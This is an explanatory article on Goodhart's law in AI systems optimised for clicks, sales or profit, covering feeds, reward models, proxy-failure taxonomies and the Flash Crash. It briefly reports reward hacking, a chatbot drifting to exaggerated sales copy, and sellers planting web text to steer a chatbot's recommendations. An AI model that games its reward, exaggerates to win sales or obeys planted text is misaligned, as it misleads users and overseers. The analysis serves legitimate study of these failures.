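# Goodhart's law in AI systems optimised for market or media outcomes rather than accuracy

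## What it means to optimise an AI system for sales, clicks or profit

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once somebody uses it as a target. It applies to AI because developers build most AI systems by choosing a number and adjusting the system until the number improves. Often the number measures a commercial or public outcome, such as sales, clicks, votes, ratings or trading profit. These outcomes are easy to count and are usually related to whether the system's output is true or useful. But a system can get better at producing them while its accuracy stays the same or sometimes falls.

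A social media feed might have room to show a person ten posts out of a thousand. A model estimates the probability that the person will click on each post, and the software shows the ten with the highest estimates. The person has opened the app to find out how a vote count is going. One post correctly reports that counting continues and that a result will come tomorrow, and the model gives it a 3% chance of a click. Another post falsely claims that officials have stopped the count, and the model gives it 9%. The software places the false post above the accurate one, though both click estimates may be exactly right.

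Accurate news of the count is the *goal*, meaning what the designer, the user or the public wants from the system. Clicks are the *proxy*, the quantity the system raises instead. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, treat this substitution as normal in the field. A company would like to know what people enjoy, but it counts clicks because those are what it can measure. Ranking by clicks probably still beats showing posts at random, because people skip spam and posts in languages they cannot read.

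*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the system selects or trains for the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) formalise this in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Each possible state *s* has a goal value G(s), which nobody can act on directly, and a proxy value M(s). The operator admits only states with M(s) ≥ c, so raising the cut-off c raises the pressure. Showing the top 500 of a thousand posts in a feed mostly removes junk, while showing only the top ten selects from the far end of the click distribution, where a false report of a stopped count is much more likely to appear. A *Goodhart effect* occurs when optimising the proxy weakens or reverses its link to the goal.

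Real feeds predict more than clicks. X, formerly Twitter, released the code of its main feed on 20 January 2026, according to the trade-press report PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*. The model estimates the probability of fifteen different actions for each post, which PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists, and the software combines them into a weighted score:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

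Here each p is the probability of one action and each w is its weight. Eleven of the actions signal interest (such as liking, replying, clicking and lingering) and four signal displeasure ("not interested", muting, blocking and reporting). None of them is a judgement about truth. Reporting comes closest, but people report posts for many reasons. When the company published an earlier version of its code in 2023, Narayanan (2023), in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, found a standard algorithm for predicting *engagement*, the general name for measured user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, comments and shares. He wrote that most major platforms use the same kind of algorithm.

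### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. The money in an economy can be counted in several ways, known as monetary aggregates, and each country tended to pick the aggregate with the steadiest past relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year, as he recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* lists his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", which the bank printed in 1976, as the first reference to the law.

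Goodhart had little evidence for his law, and he calls the sentence stating it a throwaway line based on limited observation. An oil shock and a property boom and bust had just disrupted economic relations of every kind, but he noticed that the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets. This detail matters most because luck does not explain it. If a bank picks the steadiest of several series, some of that steadiness was luck, so the series will later look more like the others, but luck gives no reason for it to look worse than them. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, another Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites a 1985 study by Andersen that is consistent with this. In each of the developed economies Andersen examined, the targeted aggregate had a different relation to the economy from the untargeted ones.

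Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularities Goodhart warned about are real rather than spurious, but depend heavily on the institutions in place during the years the data cover. Similarly, if clicks on a feed correlated with quality in last year's logs, they did so under last year's ranking, among authors who wrote for that ranking.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied the evaluation of social programmes, reached a related conclusion at about the same time and, according to Manheim and Garrabrant, arguably has priority. Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Thomas and Uminsky retell a case from English hospitals in the 2000s that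 illustrates both the corruption of the indicator and the distortion of the activity it measures. Under targets for emergency department waiting times, official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients said so in a survey. Some hospitals also cancelled scheduled operations to move staff into the emergency room.

Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from her 1997 paper on the audit of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’* (2009 online edition), and closely follows one in Hoskin's *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996).

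These claims differ in ways that matter for the evidence. Goodhart described a statistical relation that an authority tries to steer by, and his claim does not require anyone to cheat. Campbell wrote about people with a stake in the number. He made the damage a matter of degree, and he alone of the three stated that the underlying activity suffers. Strathern's slogan, taken by itself, covers any measure and any target and allows for no degrees. It is the most popular version, but also the strongest and the easiest to refute, since a feed that ranks by clicks still keeps out spam. A measure can also get worse while the thing it measures improves. Pupils drilled for an exam may know more than before, even though their marks have become a less reliable guide to which of them are better students. Evidence that clicks have stopped tracking quality therefore does not establish that quality has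 fallen.

### How an outcome becomes a target

Thomas and Uminsky point out that training a neural network means finding parameters (the numbers inside the network that fix its behaviour) that reduce a cost function, so in deep learning the measure is the target by definition. This is also true of a network that engineers train on verified answers. The size of the gap between proxy and goal depends on which measure engineers choose and how it affects the system. Clicks, sales or profit usually affect a system in one of four ways.

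To build a feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks, engineers first train a model on logs of past behaviour to predict clicks accurately. Clicks become the target only afterwards, when the software sorts posts by those predictions. The same method works on text from a language model. The language model generates a hundred replies, a *reward model* (a second model trained to predict a human judgement or reaction) scores each one, and the user receives the reply with the highest score. Ranking selects among existing outputs without changing the person or model that wrote them, which limits how much it can improve the result. On average, the best of a hundred random replies is at about the 99th percentile of what the language model would have written anyway, by the reward model's scores.

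In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Formally, it looks for the parameters θ that maximise the expected reward E[R(x)] over outputs x that the model itself produces. R might be the profit on a trade, a sale at the end of a conversation or the score from a reward model. Because training changes the model, it can lead to outputs that the original model would practically never have produced. Thomas and Uminsky mention a reimplementation of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that learned to pass forever whenever passing was an allowed move, which is usually called reward hacking.

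Developers can also *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further, on the outputs that people choose. The model writes many versions, an audience or a market picks some of them, and the developers train the model to imitate those. Let p(x) be the probability that the model initially writes output x, and w(x) the chance that x is picked. After one round, a model that faithfully copies the picked outputs will write x with a probability proportional to p(x)·w(x). After k rounds, the probability is proportional to p(x)·w(x)ᵏ, as long as the chances of being picked stay fixed.

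Suppose a shop's chatbot writes plain and exaggerated product descriptions in equal numbers, and that plain ones lead to a sale 4% of the time and exaggerated ones 6%. In the first batch, 60% of the descriptions that lead to a sale are exaggerated. After five rounds of training on the descriptions that sell, the chatbot exaggerates 88% of the time, but its sales rate has risen only from 5% to about 5.8%. Anyone watching only the sales figures would see a modest improvement and have no reason to suspect that the text had changed so much.

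The last route is the live test, or A/B test. A company shows version A of a system to one random group of users and version B to another, then keeps whichever version sells more. The test selects between whole systems without changing their parameters, whereas ranking selects between single outputs. Clicks or sales can therefore become the target at this stage even if engineers trained both versions purely for accuracy. One test exerts little optimisation pressure because it selects between only two versions. But a company that runs hundreds of tests, each starting from the last winner, is in effect training the system slowly, with its engineers supplying the variations.

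Most companies mix the routes, for instance by retraining this month's click predictor on clicks from last month's ranking. Human authors also adapt to the ranking, so the pool of posts changes even where the software only ranks. An experiment that re-ranks a fixed set of posts is therefore weak evidence of how years of ranking would change the posts themselves.

### What counts as accurate

A claim is accurate if it matches the facts. Researchers usually measure a text's accuracy by splitting it into checkable statements and calculating the share that are true. This method doesn't detect when a text misleads by leaving things out.

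A forecast needs more care, because one event cannot show whether "70%" was right. The answer is a *scoring rule*, a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is a common one. It charges the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

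q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. A scoring rule is called *proper* if honest reporting gives the best expected score. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so expects a penalty of 0.21. Saying 100% to sound confident raises the expected penalty to 0.30.

The accuracy of a market price, called *price informativeness*, is how closely the price tracks the asset's true value. One measure is the fraction of uncertainty about the value v that knowing the price P removes: 1 − Var(v | P)/Var(v), which runs from 0 to 1. Nobody can observe a share's true value at the time, so researchers compare prices with later earnings, or simulate a market in which they set the value themselves. A trader's profit, by contrast, depends on buying for less than the selling price, whether or not either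 price was accurate.

Accuracy can also mean how well a model predicts its recorded data, and a model can be accurate in this sense while tracking the wrong thing. Thomas and Uminsky describe work by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who looked for the entries in medical records that best predicted a stroke. Several of the best predictors, including accidental injuries and colonoscopies, made no medical sense. Patients received the billing code for a stroke only after seeing a doctor and being tested, so the model was to a large extent finding people who use a lot of health care. Similarly, a feed's model can predict clicks very well without indicating whether the posts are true.

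User satisfaction is a separate target. Researchers measure it through *stated preferences*, what people say they want, and contrast these with *revealed preferences*, what observers infer from behaviour. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that an engagement-based algorithm had selected for them. Ranking by stated preferences reduced angry and partisan content, though it may have reinforced echo chambers. These results concern satisfaction and, because hostility and division affect society, public welfare. Many studies of feeds measure only these outcomes, which don't establish accuracy, since readers can be satisfied with a false article and a calm feed can contain errors.

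### Whose goal is missed

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect by reference to a goal "which the optimizer intends", so whether a commercial system shows one depends on what the company wants. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers. If a company wants advertising revenue, and revenue rises when clicks do, then clicks are a working proxy and the company has met its goal, even though a reader who now believes that officials stopped the count is worse off.

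A company that gains by serving its users badly has a conflict of interest. Economists call the harm to people outside that relationship, such as voters who have never opened the app, an external cost. The outcome is a Goodhart effect only from the perspective of users or the public, who wanted accurate news and had relied on popularity as a rough sign of accuracy.

Campbell discussed a school experiment in Texarkana, in the United States, in which private contractors' pay depended on their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the test. They argued that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that test, and by that definition they were right.

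A firm can also miss its own goal. Thomas and Uminsky describe how the bank Wells Fargo used cross-selling to measure long-term customer relationships and ended up with 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. A trading firm runs the same risk when it chooses a strategy by its *backtest*, a test on past prices, because the strategy may lose money when the firm uses it. But a fund that makes money while prices drift away from true values has met its goal, and any harm falls on others.

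A firm that would change its AI system's target if it knew everything has a measurement problem, and better measurement will help. If it would keep the target, better measurement won't help, and any remedy has to change what is profitable, through liability, regulation or the loss of customers.

Outsiders can seldom say with confidence which goal a company's metric serves. Google wrote in 2012 that more watching on YouTube was a signal of happier viewers. If Google meant this, a misleading video that holds people's attention is a failure by the company's own standard, but if watch time mattered because it sells advertisements, the same video is a success. The announcement is consistent with both goals, and a company's response when it learns of such videos is better evidence of which one it has.

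## Four ways a measure and a goal come apart

A feed's clicks can stop tracking accuracy by chance (regressional Goodhart), because the feed has moved outside the range anyone tested (extremal), because the company interfered with what clicks measure (causal), or because authors learned to game clicks (adversarial). Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguished these four mechanisms in an online post, and David Manheim helped him write it up as a paper, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2018).

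Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart first discussed, because he and others who proposed similar laws never stated their ideas formally. The taxonomy is useful for diagnosing a failure, but it is poor evidence of what Goodhart meant.

Regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection alone, such as ranking existing posts. Causal effects require an intervention that changes the posts, the readers or the score. Adversarial effects require another party with its own aims.

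### Regressional Goodhart

In the simplest model, the proxy M is the goal G plus independent noise N (M = G + N). In a feed, G might be how well a post informs its readers, and N everything else that affects its click score, such as a striking photo or a lucky test audience. Posts with very high scores tend to have both a high G and a high N, so selecting for the score also selects for the noise.

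Take 1,000 independent posts, with G and N both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The highest of 1,000 draws from this distribution is about 3.24 on average, so that is the expected goal value of the best post in the pool. M has variance 2, which puts the top click score at about 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.58. The expected goal value of a post with score m is

E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N)) = m/2,

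so the post with the top score has an expected goal value of about 2.29. The other half of its score is noise.

Ranking by clicks loses about 0.95 here compared with a perfect ranking, but gains 2.29 over picking a post at random. In a pool of ten posts, the top-scoring post has a goal value of 1.09 and the best post 1.54. In a pool of 10,000, these values rise to 2.72 and 3.85. More selection widens the gap but still improves the result, because a post with score m has an expected goal value of m/2, so a higher-scoring post is always better on average. This relies on the noise being normal. If the error has much heavier tails than the goal, strong selection can become useless or even harmful, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises.

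A fund runs into the same problem when it uses a model to value 1,000 shares and buys those that look most underpriced. Some are underpriced, and others only look that way because the model overvalues them. Picking the best of many backtests has the same flaw.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that a Bayesian estimate removes this predictable disappointment by pulling each score towards the typical value. In the example, this halves every score but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the fund or the feed still selects the same option, with a more realistic estimate of its value.

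The correction changes the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one post got 3 clicks from 10 viewings (30%) and another got 2,000 from 10,000 (20%). If a typical post gets 5%, and the company gives that prior knowledge the weight of 100 viewings, the estimates become 7% and 20%, reversing the order. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a more cautious version that Jeunen and Goethals developed for recommender systems. Their system ranks each item by a lower bound on its predicted reward, so an uncertain prediction counts for less. Both methods improve the estimate of clicks, but they don't help when a photo reliably attracts clicks to a false story.

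The company can check for luck by showing its top post to a second random audience. If the click rate drops, some of the first result was chance. The photo will affect clicks in this test too, so someone also has to check the posts for accuracy. If noise is the only problem, the high-scoring posts will be less accurate than their scores implied but still more accurate than the rest.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this is not Goodhart's law, because the proxy was imperfect before anyone used it and is no worse a guide at the top of its range. In the example, each extra point of score goes with half a point more of the goal on average, at every level of score. The correlation between score and goal does fall, from 0.71 among all posts to about 0.30 among the top 1%, only because the scores in that group are so close together.

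The objection is largely right about Goodhart's own case, since noise cannot explain why the targeted monetary aggregates seemed to break down worst. Manheim and Garrabrant include the regressional effect because it affects every inexact measure.

### Extremal Goodhart

In regressional Goodhart, the relation between score and goal is the same everywhere. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches values that were rare or absent in the original data, where the relation is different. The model may be too simple for the new range, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, or the world itself may behave differently there, which they call a change in regime.

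Let the value to a reader of spending t minutes a day in a news feed be

G(t) = t − t²/120.

The first minutes bring the main news, and later ones increasingly bring rumour. The value is 22.5 at 30 minutes a day, peaks at 30 after an hour and falls to zero after two hours. Suppose the company has data only on people who spend up to 30 minutes, spread evenly over that range. The best-fitting straight line is M(t) = 0.75t + 1.25. It explains about 99% of the variation in value and is never off by more than 1.25 in that range, so the company would reasonably conclude that more time is better. For someone who spends two hours a day, the line predicts a value of 91, but the true value is 0.

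This is model insufficiency. The same formula holds from the first minute to the last, but the straight line omits a term that hardly matters below 30 minutes. Manheim and Garrabrant write the proxy as M = G + G′, where G′ is the error from simplifying. A better model would solve the problem. The company could detect the missing term because an extra minute is worth half as much at 30 minutes as at the start, but it could easily miss this in real, noisy data.

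In a change of regime, the relation itself is different beyond some point a:

G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a.

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, whose relationship to height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. In a feed, a similar change might come at five hours a day, when many of the recorded minutes are videos playing to people who have fallen asleep. Even a very flexible model of shorter sessions could not reveal this, because nobody in those data was asleep.

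A bond fund that buys whatever has the highest yield can lose money. Among sound borrowers, a higher yield usually means a higher return, but the highest yields mostly reflect how close the borrower is to failing. Suppose the fund recovers 40% of its money when a bond defaults. A one-year bond that yields 5% and has a 1% chance of default has an expected return of about 4.4%. One that yields 25% and has a 40% chance of default has an expected return of −9%.

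Demski and Garrabrant warn that weak optimisation may give no sign that the proxy will later diverge from the goal. A company can test for this by optimising harder in steps and measuring the goal directly at each step. If accuracy rises, levels off and then falls while the proxy keeps rising, well-behaved noise cannot be the explanation. The test is most informative when authors and readers have had no time to adapt, since their reactions could produce the same curve.

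One partial remedy is to optimise less. Demski and Garrabrant describe *quantilization*, in which the system picks at random from the top fraction f of a trusted pool instead of taking the best item. Suppose the proxy overrates posts in the pool by c on average. In the worst case, all the overrating falls on the top fraction, so the expected overrating of the chosen post is at most c/f. This cap is 10c for the top tenth and 100c for the top hundredth. Its usefulness depends on the quality of the pool, and somebody has to know c without being able to measure the goal for each post. Thomas and Uminsky also point out that the method reduces performance somewhat.

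### Causal Goodhart

A causal Goodhart effect occurs when somebody raises the proxy in a way that doesn't also raise the goal. Umbrellas and rain go together, but, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.

Suppose that comments on news posts used to be a good sign. An informative post interested its readers, and interested readers commented:

informative post → interest → comments.

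The company now wants more comments, and it could get them by showing each post to the people most likely to quarrel over it. The posts would be no more informative, and a long comment thread would now mainly indicate an argument. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *metric manipulation*, because the action sets the metric without affecting anything earlier in the chain.

The company could instead act on interest, the step in the middle, by putting a teasing headline on every post. This is an *intermediary intervention*. Readers become curious whatever the post contains, so more of them comment, though the quality of the posts may not have changed. If interest depended only on the headline, comments would carry no information about the quality of the post.

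Comments and quality may also have a *shared cause*. Important subjects attract both careful reporters and many comments, so quality and comments can be correlated even if neither affects the other. If a post's quality is its importance plus independent noise, its number of comments is the same importance plus separate independent noise, and importance and both noise terms have variance 1, then the correlation between quality and comments is 0.5. If the company shows only posts about the most important subjects, importance no longer varies and the correlation drops to 0. The average post may well have improved, but comments can no longer help the company choose among the remaining posts, so pushing further on comments is wasted effort at best.

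This can happen even when the company understands everything correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a planner who uses an accurate model of wind speeds to place windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind. In a similar trading example, a fund holds 900,000 shares of a small company at $10 and judges its trading program by the market value of its holdings. The program buys another 100,000 shares, which pushes the price up to $11, and the original holding gains $900,000 on paper. The business is worth the same as before, and the price will probably fall again when the program tries to sell.

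If quarrelsome posts were already in the pool and the feed only ranked them higher, Manheim and Garrabrant would call the result regressional or extremal, not causal. In their account, comments would have an additional cause that the company ignored. That cause would add noise and worsen the regressional effect, or produce an extremal effect if it behaved unusually at high values.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) models an ignored cause of this kind. Users choose the item with the highest weighted sum of *enrichment*, the benefit they get from it, and *temptation*. If both weights are 0.5, a documentary with enrichment 5 and temptation 1 scores 3. If the feed adds a clip with enrichment 1 and temptation 8, the clip scores 4.5, so the user picks it and their benefit falls from 5 to 1.

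The difference between selecting and intervening matters when building a better proxy from old data. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat the value of a tweet as a hidden yes-or-no variable and estimate its probability from what the user did. They note that a person may reply out of anger or click just to find out more. To tie the hidden variable to something observable, they assume that a user who clicks "See less often" almost certainly did not value the tweet. To estimate how often each behaviour goes with value, they compare tweets that Twitter sent at random with tweets that its algorithm chose, assuming that the chosen tweets were more valuable on average. In their model, fitted to data from millions of users, a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger than a click.

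The comparison assumes that people respond to a valued tweet in the same way whether it was shown at random or selected by the algorithm. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, because if the algorithm has been optimised for clicks, users may click more on the tweets it selects for reasons unrelated to value. An intervention that provokes clicks or comments would invalidate the estimate in this way.

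The most direct evidence of a causal effect comes from a randomised experiment. The company raises comments on one random group of posts, leaves another group alone, and has people check what readers of each group learned. If the first group gets more comments but its readers learn no more, the earlier correlation between comments and learning did not predict the effect of raising comments. Comments might still predict learning well in the untouched group.

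### Adversarial Goodhart

Creators, advertisers and rival traders also act on the proxy once they know somebody uses it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish people who exploit the proxy for purposes they already had from people whose purposes the operator changed by offering a reward.

In the model named after Campbell's law, the platform selects on M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the platform's goal and X is another feature that raises the score. The outsider knows this and selects on M_A = G_A · X, where G_A is the outsider's goal.

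Suppose X is +1 for a sensational post and −1 for a dull one, and G_A is +1 for a post that praises a marketer's product and −1 for one that criticises it. The marketer publishes only posts for which G_A · X is +1, which are sensational praise and dull criticism. Because the feed promotes sensational posts, it spreads only the marketer's praise, even though the marketer published as much criticism as praise and did not change how the feed ranks posts.

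The other type takes its name from a story about colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly untrue. The British authorities paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the money, and the country ended up with more snakes. In a *cobra effect*, the operator adds the metric to what the agent wants:

new agent goal = old agent goal + M_R.

A platform that pays creators by the view gives them an incentive to raise its view count. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call a normal cobra effect, the agent finds a cause of the metric that was previously constant or unnoticed and changes it. Bot views, for example, were once close to zero and did not distort the count until creators started buying them. Thomas and Uminsky report that marketplaces now sell fake reviews and followers. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent selects from more options. A creator who used to write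 one headline per story writes twenty and publishes the one that gets the most clicks in a test, which worsens any existing regressional or extremal effect.

It is often hard to prove that somebody has gamed a ranking. Thomas and Uminsky describe how Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, collected 84,695 videos in one week of April 2019. YouTube was recommending a video by the Russian state outlet RT from an unusually wide range of other channels, and Chaslot took this as a sign that Russians had become adept at manipulating its algorithm. But the video had only about 55,000 views, and a video that happened to suit the algorithm would also be recommended widely.

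In trading, a common form is *spoofing*, which means placing orders intending to cancel them. Many algorithms read the order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell, and treat a large number of sell orders as a sign that the price will fall. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply places large sell orders, waits for the algorithms to sell, buys from them at the lower price and cancels the false orders. FX News Group's *CFTC imposes $200k fine on Brett Falloon and Flatiron Futures Traders* describes a recent case, with genuine orders on one side of the book and false ones on the other.

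Timing is the best clue to an adversarial effect. If the proxy worked until the operator announced it or attached money to it, and then failed mainly for people with something to gain, manipulation is a likely cause. A second measure that the operator keeps secret can help, since people can't write for a score they don't know about. Tests before launch are less useful because, as Demski and Garrabrant note, an adversary has good reason to wait until the test is over.

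### Telling the mechanisms apart

The four categories can overlap. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the adversarial category is too broad and is defined in terms of agents, while the others are defined statistically. Manheim replies that every failure involving several agents is also one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. When a spoofer manipulates a metric, for instance, the effect is causal, but another agent brings it about. "Adversarial" therefore identifies who caused the damage, and a full diagnosis also needs one of the other labels to describe how.

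The same act can belong to different categories depending on who uses the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores. This is causal Goodhart if the teacher uses the scores to judge learning, and adversarial Goodhart if a school authority uses them to judge the teacher. Thomas and Uminsky describe the adversarial case in several American states, where the cheating also hurt honest colleagues. When pupils with inflated scores moved to a new class and got ordinary marks, their new teacher appeared to have made them worse.

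Recent papers use the labels loosely, so it helps to check each paper's definition before comparing results. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a paper on agents that write software, uses "regressional" for cases where hard optimisation for speed produces code that nobody can maintain. Manheim and Garrabrant would call that extremal, because the relation between speed and quality has changed. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) derives how an agent's reports shift once the agent knows how they will be scored, and calls this causal Goodhart. It could equally be a cobra effect in the original taxonomy.

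Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the mechanisms tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and then adversarial. A small trial that finds nothing worse than noise therefore doesn't rule out trouble at full scale. But where fake clicks are cheap, manipulation may well come first.

The table sets the feed and trading examples beside similar ones for a chatbot whose replies a reward model scores.

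| Mechanism | News feed | Trading | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The top post owes some of its clicks to a lucky test audience. | The shares that look most underpriced include many that the model overrates. | The best-scoring of a hundred replies owes some of its score to the reward model's errors. |
| Extremal | Time in the feed informs people up to a point and then misinforms them. | The highest bond yields belong to borrowers close to default. | Longer replies were better in the training data, but the highest scores now go to padding. |
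| Causal | The company raises comments by showing posts to people who will quarrel. | A fund's own buying raises the value of its holdings. | Good replies used to contain more references, so developers make the chatbot add them, relevant or not. |
| Adversarial | Creators write for the ranking. | Spoofers place false orders to mislead algorithms. | Sellers plant text on web pages to make the chatbot recommend their products. |

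### One failure with several mechanisms

On 6 May 2010, US stock prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes, in what became known as the Flash Crash. Staff of the two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), released their findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They focused on a mutual fund's algorithm that was selling E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The algorithm set its pace by the previous minute's trading volume and ignored price and time, according to a passage from the findings in Mother Jones (2010).

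The algorithm used trading volume as a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. In calm conditions, heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the findings as saying that high volume is not a reliable sign of this in very volatile conditions. To that extent, the failure was extremal, since the algorithm relied on a relationship from ordinary days.

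It may also have been causal. Too few long-term investors wanted the contracts, so high-frequency traders bought them and rapidly resold them to one another. A contract that changes hands ten times adds ten to the volume, although the market has absorbed it only once. By the regulators' account, the algorithm's own sales raised the trading volume that determined how fast it sold. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, and the price fell by more than 5% in four and a half of those minutes. *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, a critique of the findings, calls the claim that higher volume fooled the algorithm into selling faster "pure speculation" and asks for a simulation or some other sound test.

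Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain, was an adversary in the market on the same day. He admitted using a program that kept large false sell orders just far enough from the current price to avoid being filled. These false orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the E-mini book, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). According to the court order, they contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, which contributed to the crash.

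How much Sarao's orders contributed to the crash is disputed. The program's orders were gone by 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the steepest fall began. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* argues that Sarao did the same thing on many other days without a crash, so his orders did not cause this one. His trading alone can't explain why the market crashed on 6 May, but it could have made an already fragile market worse, which is all the court order claims.

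## When further optimisation makes the outcome worse

Optimising a proxy harder often yields a smaller gain than the score indicates, without making the outcome worse. With normally distributed noise, as in the earlier example of 1,000 posts, the top-scoring post is still the best choice on average, so a feed that optimised less would serve its readers worse. Under other conditions, further optimisation can make the outcome worse, depending mostly on how large the proxy's rare errors are and which items have them.

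### Rare, very large errors

Suppose a feed has 100,000 posts whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 10. Each post's score equals its quality, except for 100 posts that have gone viral for reasons unrelated to quality. Going viral adds between 100 and 10,000 points to a post's score. The top half of posts by score have an average quality of 7.5, and the top 3% average 9.7. But the top 1% average 9.5, and the top 0.1% average only 5.0, no better than a random sample, because they are all viral.

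El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results of this kind for the model M = G + ξ, where the score M is the goal G plus an independent error ξ. They calculate the correlation between score and goal among only the highest-scoring items as the selection becomes stricter. The result depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

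A normally distributed error has a thin tail. The correlation among the top scores falls to zero, but extremely slowly, and the average goal value keeps rising. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, the correlation stays clearly positive until selection is stricter than roughly one item in 5 × 10²¹.

Under a power law, very large errors are much more common. If the error's density falls as x^−β with β = 3.5, errors above a given size become only 5.7 times rarer each time that size doubles. When the goal is bounded (quality between 0 and 1, for instance) and the error follows a power law, the goal and the score become negatively correlated among the top-scoring posts, so the better posts in that group tend to have lower scores.

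This happens because large errors overshoot. An error known to exceed x exceeds it by x/(β − 2) on average. A post of quality g needs an error of at least m − g to reach a high cut-off m, so the posts of that quality that get through have an average score of

m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

With β = 3.5 and a cut-off of 10, worthless posts that get through have an average score of 16.7, while perfect ones average 16. Worthless posts need more luck to reach the cut-off, and under a power law, posts that need more luck overshoot it by more on average.

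The decline can begin under mild selection. For a bounded goal and a small power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that even a proxy with a 0.99 correlation to the goal becomes risky once selection is stricter than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. If the goal also has a power-law tail, the result depends on which tail is thicker. When the goal's tail is thicker than the error's, the correlation among the top scores approaches 1, because the goal explains nearly all of the extreme scores. When the goal's tail is thinner, the correlation eventually turns negative, though in their numerical example this required selecting about one in four million.

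In these models, further selection does harm by losing what earlier selection had gained. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average goal value under extreme selection returns to the average of the whole pool, so the feed would do equally well by choosing at random. Selection can end up worse than random in the limit only if the error depends on the goal.

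### Errors that favour bad items

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail gets thicker as the goal value gets worse. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal value of the selected items falls without limit. A feed would behave like this if false stories usually got no more clicks than they deserved but occasionally got vastly more. A company would not detect the problem by checking whether its score was unbiased and equally noisy for good and bad posts.

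*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and classifies cases by how the average goal value changes as the cut-off rises.

| Label | What happens to the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | It rises to its maximum, and the score stays informative. | Independent error with a light tail, goal with a heavy tail |
| Benign | It rises to its maximum, although the correlation among the top scores falls to zero. | Normal goal and normal error |
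| Weak | It stays below its maximum. | The 100 viral posts |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum. | Heavy-tailed error that is largest for the worst items |

These labels have different meanings in the earlier paper. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call an effect strong when the correlation among the top scores is negative, so they count a bounded goal with an independent power-law error as strong. Under the 2025 definition, that case is weak because the goal returns to its average rather than its minimum.

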